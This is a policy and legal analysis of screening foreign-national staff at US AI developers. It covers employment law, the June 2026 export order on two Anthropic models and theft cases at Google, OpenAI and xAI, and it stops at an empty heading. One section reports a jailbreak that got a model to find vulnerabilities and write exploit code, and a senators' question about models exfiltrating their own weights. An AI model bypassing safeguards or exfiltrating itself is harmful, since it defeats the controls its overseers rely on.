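Title VII covers employers with 15 or more workers, which includes every large developer. It prohibits discrimination based on national origin in hiring, pay, promotion and working conditions. It also protects visa holders. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a rule based only on citizenship does not violate Title VII unless its purpose or effect is to discriminate based on national origin.

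A developer can therefore usually reject every applicant who needs a visa without violating section 1324b, but it violates Title VII if it rejects only the Chinese ones because they are Chinese. Rejecting all visa applicants still carries some risk in California. Section 1981, a civil rights statute, guarantees equal rights in making contracts. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a US citizen to use it against Meta, which he accused of preferring visa holders. A rejected visa holder could try to sue under the same statute.

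Section 1324b allows employers to require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract makes it mandatory. Title VII has a national-security exception for jobs that are subject to a security programme under a statute or executive order. A developer can therefore require citizenship for a job that needs a security clearance, but not merely because the work is sensitive.

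In April 2023 the Justice Department's Immigrant and Employee Rights Section, which enforces section 1324b, published guidance explaining that the EAR and ITAR neither require nor authorise employers to reserve jobs for US citizens. Employers have often assumed that export law gives them wider permission than it does.

The department had just settled with General Motors, which agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties. The company had combined its export-control check with its check on whether new employees may work in the United States, and had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport. Neither check required the passport, since a green card is enough for the export check and employees can choose which accepted documents to show as proof of their right to work. The settlement required General Motors to keep the two checks separate.

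Other employers had made cruder mistakes. Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 in 2019 after it misread the export rules and advertised jobs only for citizens, or only for citizens and permanent residents. The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after it kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a project to review ITAR documents. The sums are small for companies of that size, so the settlements are better evidence of how the department interprets the law than of a strong deterrent effect.

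The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that the company had for years discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and had wrongly cited export law as the reason. A federal judge halted the proceedings over how the government appoints the officials who hear such cases. The department dropped the suit in February 2025, before any tribunal had ruled on the hiring policy.

A developer hiring an engineer to look after its model weights breaks section 1324b if it advertises for US citizens only, unless a law or government contract requires this. Opening the job to everyone whom export law does not count as a foreign person is much safer under that section. The safest course is probably to take applications from anyone, ask every successful candidate the same question about export status, and keep the answers separate from the work-permission paperwork.

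Suppose the best candidate is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and part of the job involves chip technology that she needs a licence to access. The company can lawfully keep that technology from her until the licence arrives. It has a reasonable case for not hiring her at all if the job consists of little else and it has checked that a licence is unavailable or would come too late. Its case is weak if the controlled work takes up an afternoon a month, or if nobody classified the technology and a manager simply assumed that a Chinese passport would cause trouble. In either situation, the company is rejecting her because of her origin, and the rule it cites does not require that.

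The weights are the harder problem. Without an is-informed letter, a developer can't readily cite export law to justify barring all Chinese nationals from access to them. It would have to defend the ban under Title VII as its own judgement. Section 1324b would matter less once the person is on the staff, because it covers hiring and firing but not the terms of employment.

Rules about conduct and contacts are easier to defend, especially if the company asks everybody in a role the same questions. They still carry legal risk, because screening people by their contacts can end up sorting them largely by national origin, and under Title VII the employer may then have to show that the screening is related to the job and necessary for the business. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

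### Secret checks and California law

Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits how they can use outside firms to check people's backgrounds. The employer must tell the candidate in writing what the check covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. The notice and permission rules do not apply when the employer suspects the person of wrongdoing.

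Security consultants dislike the right to a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", Just Security reports. His concern is reasonable because a spy who reads the assessment learns what investigators know and perhaps how they found out.

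But the right to a copy also protects candidates from mistakes, which are a real danger here. Thousands of people share a name such as Wei Wang when it is written in the Latin alphabet, so a screening firm can easily attach one person's military research to another's file. Candidates can correct such an error only if they see the report; otherwise they just don't get the job. Just Security proposes that Congress override the state's procedures only for a defined set of sensitive AI roles. That would limit the number of people exposed to secret errors, but they would be the people whose careers depend most on the result. The proposal would be easier to accept if it let them appeal to someone independent.

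### What the senators asked

In an April 2026 letter, Senators Grassley and Banks put the same nine questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and requested written answers by 26 May, according to the text published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. They asked for counts of Chinese nationals and the roles closed to them, how each company vets and monitors staff with privileged access, and how many people can access the weights or closely related assets. They also asked about AI models that try to exfiltrate their own weights, and what government help would be useful. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* took the question about government help as a sign that the senators wanted to cooperate with the companies.

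If outsiders knew how many people can access the model weights and how many of them are Chinese nationals, they could at least say how many people a nationality rule would affect. But the senators did not promise to publish the answers, and the figures were still not public after the deadline, according to Just Security.

Their questions fit their argument only loosely. The senators cite a 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people abroad as a matter of policy, and that those with family or money in mainland China are especially vulnerable to pressure. A count of Chinese nationals leaves out a naturalised American whose mother lives in Chengdu and includes a Chinese citizen with no close relatives in China. A count by family ties would fit better, but the companies would have to question thousands of people about their parents.

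The question about closed roles is also awkward because "Chinese nationals" includes people with green cards. If a company wrote to Congress that no Chinese national may hold a certain job, it would be describing a policy that could get it sued, but saying it had no such restriction would look careless to the senators. A careful lawyer would probably describe the company's role-based controls and leave nationality out.

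### Government help with vetting

The government knows much more than companies do about foreign intelligence services. On 5 June 2026, President Trump directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI, in section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, shared threat intelligence and joint exercises that test AI systems by attacking them. A company can therefore decline, and the agencies can meet the order without vetting anyone. The memorandum also gives employees no rights they can enforce in court.

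Just Security suggests that the government could help by keeping the sensitive information and sending the company only a recommendation about a person's access. This would avoid giving a counterintelligence report to a candidate, but neither the employee nor the employer could check the reasons. Because a recommendation is not a legal requirement, a company that followed one and excluded a Chinese engineer might still have to defend itself under Title VII without knowing the evidence.

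The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. Section 4(c) does not require them to publish the results, so the public may not know whether vetting has begun. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

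The White House AI task force has not set any publicly reported rule for company staff. It is a coordinating body without broad regulatory powers, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, according to STL.News (2026). The report is therefore due at about the start of February 2027. The task force's first meeting set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has talked about using outside auditors to check companies' safety and security, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such auditors might well look at how a developer screens its staff, but Kupor did not propose a screening standard.

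The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force in November. Its six jobs include coordinating investigations and writing guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That guidance could affect employees more than anything the White House task force has done so far, because companies worried about how prosecutors will judge them tend to vet more people than the law requires.

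When the department announced the OpenAI arrest in October, it said that the prosecution supported a national security presidential memorandum on protecting American advances in superintelligence, according to IANS, which gave neither a number nor a title. This may be NSPM-11, since section 4(c) concerns the security of advanced AI. There is some reason for doubt, because the department's memorandum setting up its task force, dated the same day as the announcement, refers to a presidential mandate that American leadership "be safeguarded against compromise", a phrase that does not appear in NSPM-11.

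A presidential memorandum gives orders to federal agencies, so it has limited direct effect on company staff. To make a private developer vet or exclude employees, an agency would need a power granted by Congress, and the obvious one is the Commerce Department's power over exports. Administration officials had already raised the idea of barring foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites. Industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026, but that same month Commerce used its export powers to similar effect against Anthropic.

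## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Anthropic models

Commerce's order to Anthropic is the only known case of the US government barring foreign nationals as a class, including a developer's own staff, from a frontier AI model. It lasted 18 days. Officials feared that outsiders would use the models for cyberattacks and did not publicly accuse any employee of theft.

### Three letters in eighteen days

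Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's warning reached the White House. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause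 the release, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he said Anthropic would need a licence until further notice to send either model to any destination or release it to any "foreign person", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He expressly included deemed exports, so the requirement covered a German engineer working in San Francisco as well as a customer in Berlin.

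The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, after two weeks of talks. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list held more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. For four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic could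 use Mythos 5 without a licence but not Fable 5, which has the same underlying model and more safeguards.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day.

### Misuse by outsiders, not theft by staff

The government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how much the bypass had unlocked. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. If he was right, the alarm made sense, because Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards, and a bypass that reached them would have made them available to any subscriber.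 An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

Anthropic maintained that the bypass had exposed no unusual capability. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. In the company's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

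These results considerably weaken the case for the order, because a Chinese military hacker could have gotten the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The tests covered only one technique, so they can't rule out a worse one, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that works across many kinds of attack.

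Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model only to a short list of government-approved partners. This suggests officials were worried about the technology as well as about Anthropic, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

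Reports also linked the order to China. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely tied to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic's spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with Anthropic, according to Fortune. Even if officials had this concern in mind, it was about a customer, not Anthropic's staff.

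In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, joint research and work on a common industry standard. None of these published commitments concerns vetting employees. According to DW, Lutnick's final letter likewise tied lifting the controls to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks.

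An American can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner can, so nationality was a poor way to separate safe users from dangerous ones. Commerce probably used it because it had to rely on export law, which covers only foreign recipients. In this episode, there was no allegation against Anthropic's staff at any point on the four-level leakage scale, including attempted access.

### Two legal grounds and a novel reach

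According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS send a letter requiring a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user or be put to a military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick warned of that risk in general terms but did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

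Commerce has fairly regularly sent private letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and they often precede public rules. Lawyers found it novel to use such a letter to control a model and to apply the restriction worldwide.

Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce also treated remote use of the model as a release, contrary to its earlier opinions on cloud software, and used a provision aimed at a few countries to restrict people from every foreign country. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person,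 regardless of country or use, "without precedent". The requirement applied even to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic.

Commerce might defend its view of access by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On that argument, letting someone use the model lets them slowly copy it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The EAR also exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to source code.

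The essay concludes that giving employees access to the weights themselves probably does release technology, because the weights and the model's architecture together are the entire working model. Rozenshtein also thinks export law fits the weights best. But customers who send prompts over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would apply only to Anthropic's foreign employees.

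The government's legal case is strongest against foreign employees, whom it had not accused of anything, and weakest against the customers whose misuse it feared. If Commerce wanted an order that would survive in court, a bar on foreign staff would be the easiest to write.

Commerce could have published a rule instead. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above a stated technical threshold in a temporary category of the control list. Developers would then know whether the rule covered their models, and Commerce would have to explain what makes a model dangerous.

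### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Members of its software team work from Canada and had lost access to Fable 5 overnight. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

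Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reported. It also claimed that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls imposed under a separate sanctions law. Lutnick had not cited that law, so a judge might never have ruled on that claim. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, said he sued because the order set a precedent that the government could use against other developers, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

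Legion voluntarily dropped its claims days after Commerce lifted the controls, before any court ruled on these arguments (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Even a ruling for Legion could have left open whether Commerce may bar Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco from accessing the weights, because Legion's developers used the model by sending prompts from Canada.

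### Commerce's account to Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order in July before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. Democrats on the committee objected to the use of private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

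Commerce did not need the State, Defense or Energy departments to sign off before it imposed the licence requirement on all of Anthropic's foreign employees at once. Those departments do take part in the review if Anthropic applies for a licence for a single employee, such as an Indian engineer.

Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards, both old and new, were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless the centre had rated the safeguards lower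 in June or officials judged that even strong safeguards were not enough for this model.

In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what legal authority it had for such orders, what recourse companies have, and how officials would avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no real risk (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

### Effects inside Anthropic

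Foreign employees without a licence lost legal access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. They could still use Anthropic's other models. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals, but the company has not said how many. Its H-1B approvals are a poor estimate of the number because they leave out people on other visas and staff abroad.

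Even less is public about how the order affected their work. Anthropic had not commented on internal access when Financial Express published *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* shortly after the order. In its statements of 12 and 30 June, Anthropic did not mention how many employees lost access, which projects stopped or whether American colleagues kept working on the models.

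Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Anthropic finished its new classifier while Fable 5 was still closed to foreign staff, so the restriction did not prevent the repair. It may have delayed the repair or left the work to fewer people, but Anthropic has not described who did what.

Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from American ones within hours, so the order was an unfair test of feasibility. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that Fable 5 had come back on 18 June with nationality checks, then withdrew the claim. With months to prepare, a developer could ask for customers' passports, as banks do, but would probably lose many customers. Sorting employees by their immigration papers is much easier, so a bar on staff alone is probably feasible. The June episode doesn't show this, because nobody outside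 Anthropic knows how the company applied the order internally.

Most of the visible harm came from the worldwide shutdown. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and the shutdown angered allied governments, who found that Washington could end their access without warning. A bar on foreign staff would cause none of this, but it would lead to lost work and lost recruits. Those losses are harder to see, and nobody measured them in June.

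Other developers took the threat seriously. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere (The State of AI, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic*, 2026, summarising a report in The Information). His message is evidence that the industry was worried, but not that anyone left or turned down a job.

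The episode offers almost no evidence on whether barring foreign access protects secrets. There was no known theft for the order to stop, and 18 days without one would mean little, because thefts are rare and often discovered late. The order covered two models but not the training code or research methods, which a rival might most want to steal. Foreign engineers who had helped build the models still knew how they had done it, and the order did not make it harder for an American employee to sell the weights.

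### The earlier idea of barring foreign staff

According to The Information, officials had suggested barring foreign staff before the jailbreak, but industry opposition kept the bar out of the June executive order. CNN's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) gives a similar but weaker account. A source with knowledge of the early discussions told CNN that someone had raised a ban on foreign nationals working on such models, but that it never made it into a draft. Both reports rest on unnamed sources, and neither shows how senior the idea's supporters were.

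The second letter is evidence against reading the June order as another way to carry out the same plan, because Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restrictions when he first began to relax them. If the administration had regarded these employees as the main danger, it would more likely have exempted them last. But Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and the final withdrawal applied only to these two models. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers had now seen how BIS could restrict their models if they ignored the June executive order's voluntary scheme for early government access. Commerce can use that power again with a single letter, and it covers a company's own foreign staff as well as its customers.

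## Theft and spying cases at AI developers

No employee of a frontier AI developer has a standing conviction for spying for a foreign government. A former Google engineer has a standing conviction for stealing trade secrets, and a former OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial for eavesdropping. Prosecutors and companies have made accusations in at least four other cases. These cases are well documented, but the list is incomplete.

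### Linwei Ding, Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree, joined Google in 2019 and got a green card in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They could help a rival build a data centre for training large models but did not contain model weights.

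Press reports give different totals because prosecutors changed what they counted. They alleged over 500 files in the first indictment, in March 2024, and more than 1,000 unique files in the second, in February 2025, then counted pages instead of files at trial.

Ding was also building a career in China. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer at Rongshu, a start-up there. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. They also alleged that while he was in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

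In its account of the verdict, the Justice Department traced the files to Ding's cloud account and then, in December 2023, to his personal computer. It described no transfer to anyone in China. That puts the theft at (c) on the four-level scale, information taken out of the organisation, rather than (d), delivery to a foreign company or government. However, Ding was running a Chinese company when he downloaded the files, so the case would be at (d) if the founder and the company were treated as one.

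A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and kept the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

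Chhabria's order concerned what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Some of the prosecutors' most striking evidence of a government link dates from late 2023, when he applied to a state-backed talent plan in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China match international standards in computing power. Chhabria's view seems to be that an engineer who steals files for his own start-up and seeks state support afterwards has committed theft but not economic espionage.

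Ding was sentenced on 1 September, though some headlines confused the January verdict with the sentence. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Chhabria gave him 12 months minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. This exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria thought did not fully reflect a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

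Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities. The government can impose sanctions without a trial, so they show its view of those companies but do not prove that the companies received Google's files.

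Google detected Ding's theft late, and at first found only part of it. According to the 2024 indictment, the company noticed an upload he made from China in early December 2023, and an investigator questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Later that month he downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It searched his network history and found a year of uploads, the first made 19 months earlier.

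Export law would not have kept the files from him, because he already had a green card when he began copying them. Google's conflict-of-interest rules covered his outside companies but relied on him to declare them. Tighter limits on what staff can send to personal accounts and earlier review of the logs would have had the best chance of stopping him.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI

When the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October 2026, investigators had a recorder, but there was no public evidence of any recordings. The Los Angeles Times, citing the criminal complaint, reported that OpenAI had recovered no files from the device's memory card. On that evidence, his case counted as (b), attempted or improper access.

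On 23 November, prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on the former OpenAI engineer's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), they said he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and kept AI-generated transcripts of some. He had also apparently uploaded at least some of them to Dropbox, a file-sharing service. His phone held a photograph of what looked like a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. If the prosecutors are right, he took information out of OpenAI, and the case moves to (c).

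The same evidence suggests that the bugging lasted longer than the two days in the original complaint. Prosecutors now say that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times story, puts the total at more than 160 hours of audio. At least one recording captured a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. The recorder may have been in place earlier, or Alfozan may have used another one, such as the second device that staff allegedly found in his bag.

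Prosecutors have cited his searches and contacts as links to Saudi Arabia. They say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September. In August and September he was in touch with people from the ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha.

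Prosecutors have not shown that Alfozan gave anyone a recording. In the week before a bail hearing on 24 November, they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the hearing, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Both statements can be true, because having secret material is not enough for a theft conviction.

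Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They deny that he has "special or covert ties" to the Saudi government and say he let investigators search his phone. Prosecutors have emphasised the plane tickets that a Saudi military official bought for Alfozan's wife and son. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, his lawyer replied that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, and that she left because of a visa problem and plans to come back. In The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), his first lawyer, William Pernik, regretted that his client's birthplace had attracted the most attention.

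The tinkerer explanation fits the device, which sells for $24, better than it fits a library of meetings he had no right to attend, sorted by date and subject. The spying explanation still has no known recipient, and some of his Saudi contacts were quite open. He hosted a round table that the minister attended, and a venture capital firm in Riyadh lists him as a partner.

The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused him bail in October but granted it on 24 November, on a $1 million bond. Tse said the case was not, for now, a "spy story", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Alfozan must wear a tracking device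 and may not contact OpenAI employees, according to ABC Color's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026). On 25 November prosecutors asked the court to jail him again, arguing that his Saudi ties give him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that they would argue this at a hearing on 3 December. His trial is due to start on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

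According to Antena 3's summary, OpenAI found the recorder during a routine check and then put a camera in the room. The camera allegedly filmed him looking behind the television.

Export law had no bearing on Alfozan, because he has had a green card since 2020. A background check could have found his ties to Saudi Arabia without secret intelligence, but it would also flag a great many engineers who keep professional ties to their home countries. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so a ban on Saudi staff would have excluded only him, and he was the right person to exclude if the allegations are true. But before October there was no obvious reason for such a ban, and OpenAI was itself meeting with the Saudi government. Better control of the conference room and tighter limits on what staff can learn about executives' meetings from an internal AI tool would have addressed the alleged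 conduct directly, whoever was responsible.

### Google chip secrets and Iran

In February 2026, federal prosecutors in California charged three engineers (two sisters and the husband of one of them) with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The secrets concerned the security of mobile processors, not AI models. Google also designs AI chips, and a thief on either chip team would face similar controls.

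News reports said the engineers took secrets to Iran. According to the indictment, some of the material was on devices that the couple used during a trip there. Prosecutors charged theft and obstruction of justice, not economic espionage, and did not say who in Iran, if anyone, received the information. The allegations therefore reach (c). Carrying a file into a country is weaker evidence of delivery than it sounds, because people visiting relatives usually take their phones.

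Google's security systems had flagged one of the sisters in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then allegedly signed a statement saying she had not shared confidential information outside Google. That December, the night before the trip, the couple allegedly took secrets from the husband's employer, a different company, in a way that would not appear in a log of copied files.

According to press reports, one of the three Iranian-born engineers had become a US citizen, her husband had a green card, and her sister was on a student visa. If the technology was on the control list for Iran, Google needed a licence to show it to the sister on the visa, but not to the other two. No export rule could stop the family from talking at home, though access controls could limit what each of them knew.

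### Theft for a rival American company

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, over files about its Grok models. The company alleged that he had accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential material to a personal system shortly before resigning. According to the complaint, xAI found the copying in its security logs, and Li admitted in a meeting that he had taken files. In September a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

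If the allegations are true, this case also falls under (c). It may be the closest of these cases, in technical terms, to the core of a frontier developer's business, because it concerns models rather than chips or conference rooms. The alleged destination was a few miles away, and a deemed-export licence would have made no difference. The usual remedy is to restrict and review a person's access as soon as the company learns that they may leave, which is difficult to do in time if they copy the files before telling anyone.

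Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. Apple now says it has identified at least 481 stolen secrets, according to Mekelburg, in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. It alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, moved tens of thousands of confidential files and his whole work email account to a personal computer and tried to hide this, for example by obscuring confidentiality markings. The alleged secrets concern the design and manufacture of devices, not AI models. OpenAI denies the allegations and says it has "no need or desire" for Apple's secrets. It has agreed not to use any of the disputed secrets while the case continues.

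OpenAI replied with a similar accusation in a filing on 27 November. According to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026), it alleged that an employee who worked at OpenAI for six months had sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his personal phone numbers. OpenAI said he then returned to Apple and, at Apple's request, presented OpenAI's projects to Apple executives in July. If OpenAI is right, the information reached a rival, but the case is still a (c) on the scale because (d) covers only foreign recipients.

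Each company had reasons to make its accusation sound as broad as possible. Hundreds of employees have moved from Apple to OpenAI, and both companies would like to slow the other's hardware projects. The plaintiff's lawyers wrote the list of 481 secrets, so the list alone doesn't establish that all 481 existed or that anyone stole them.

### American defendants

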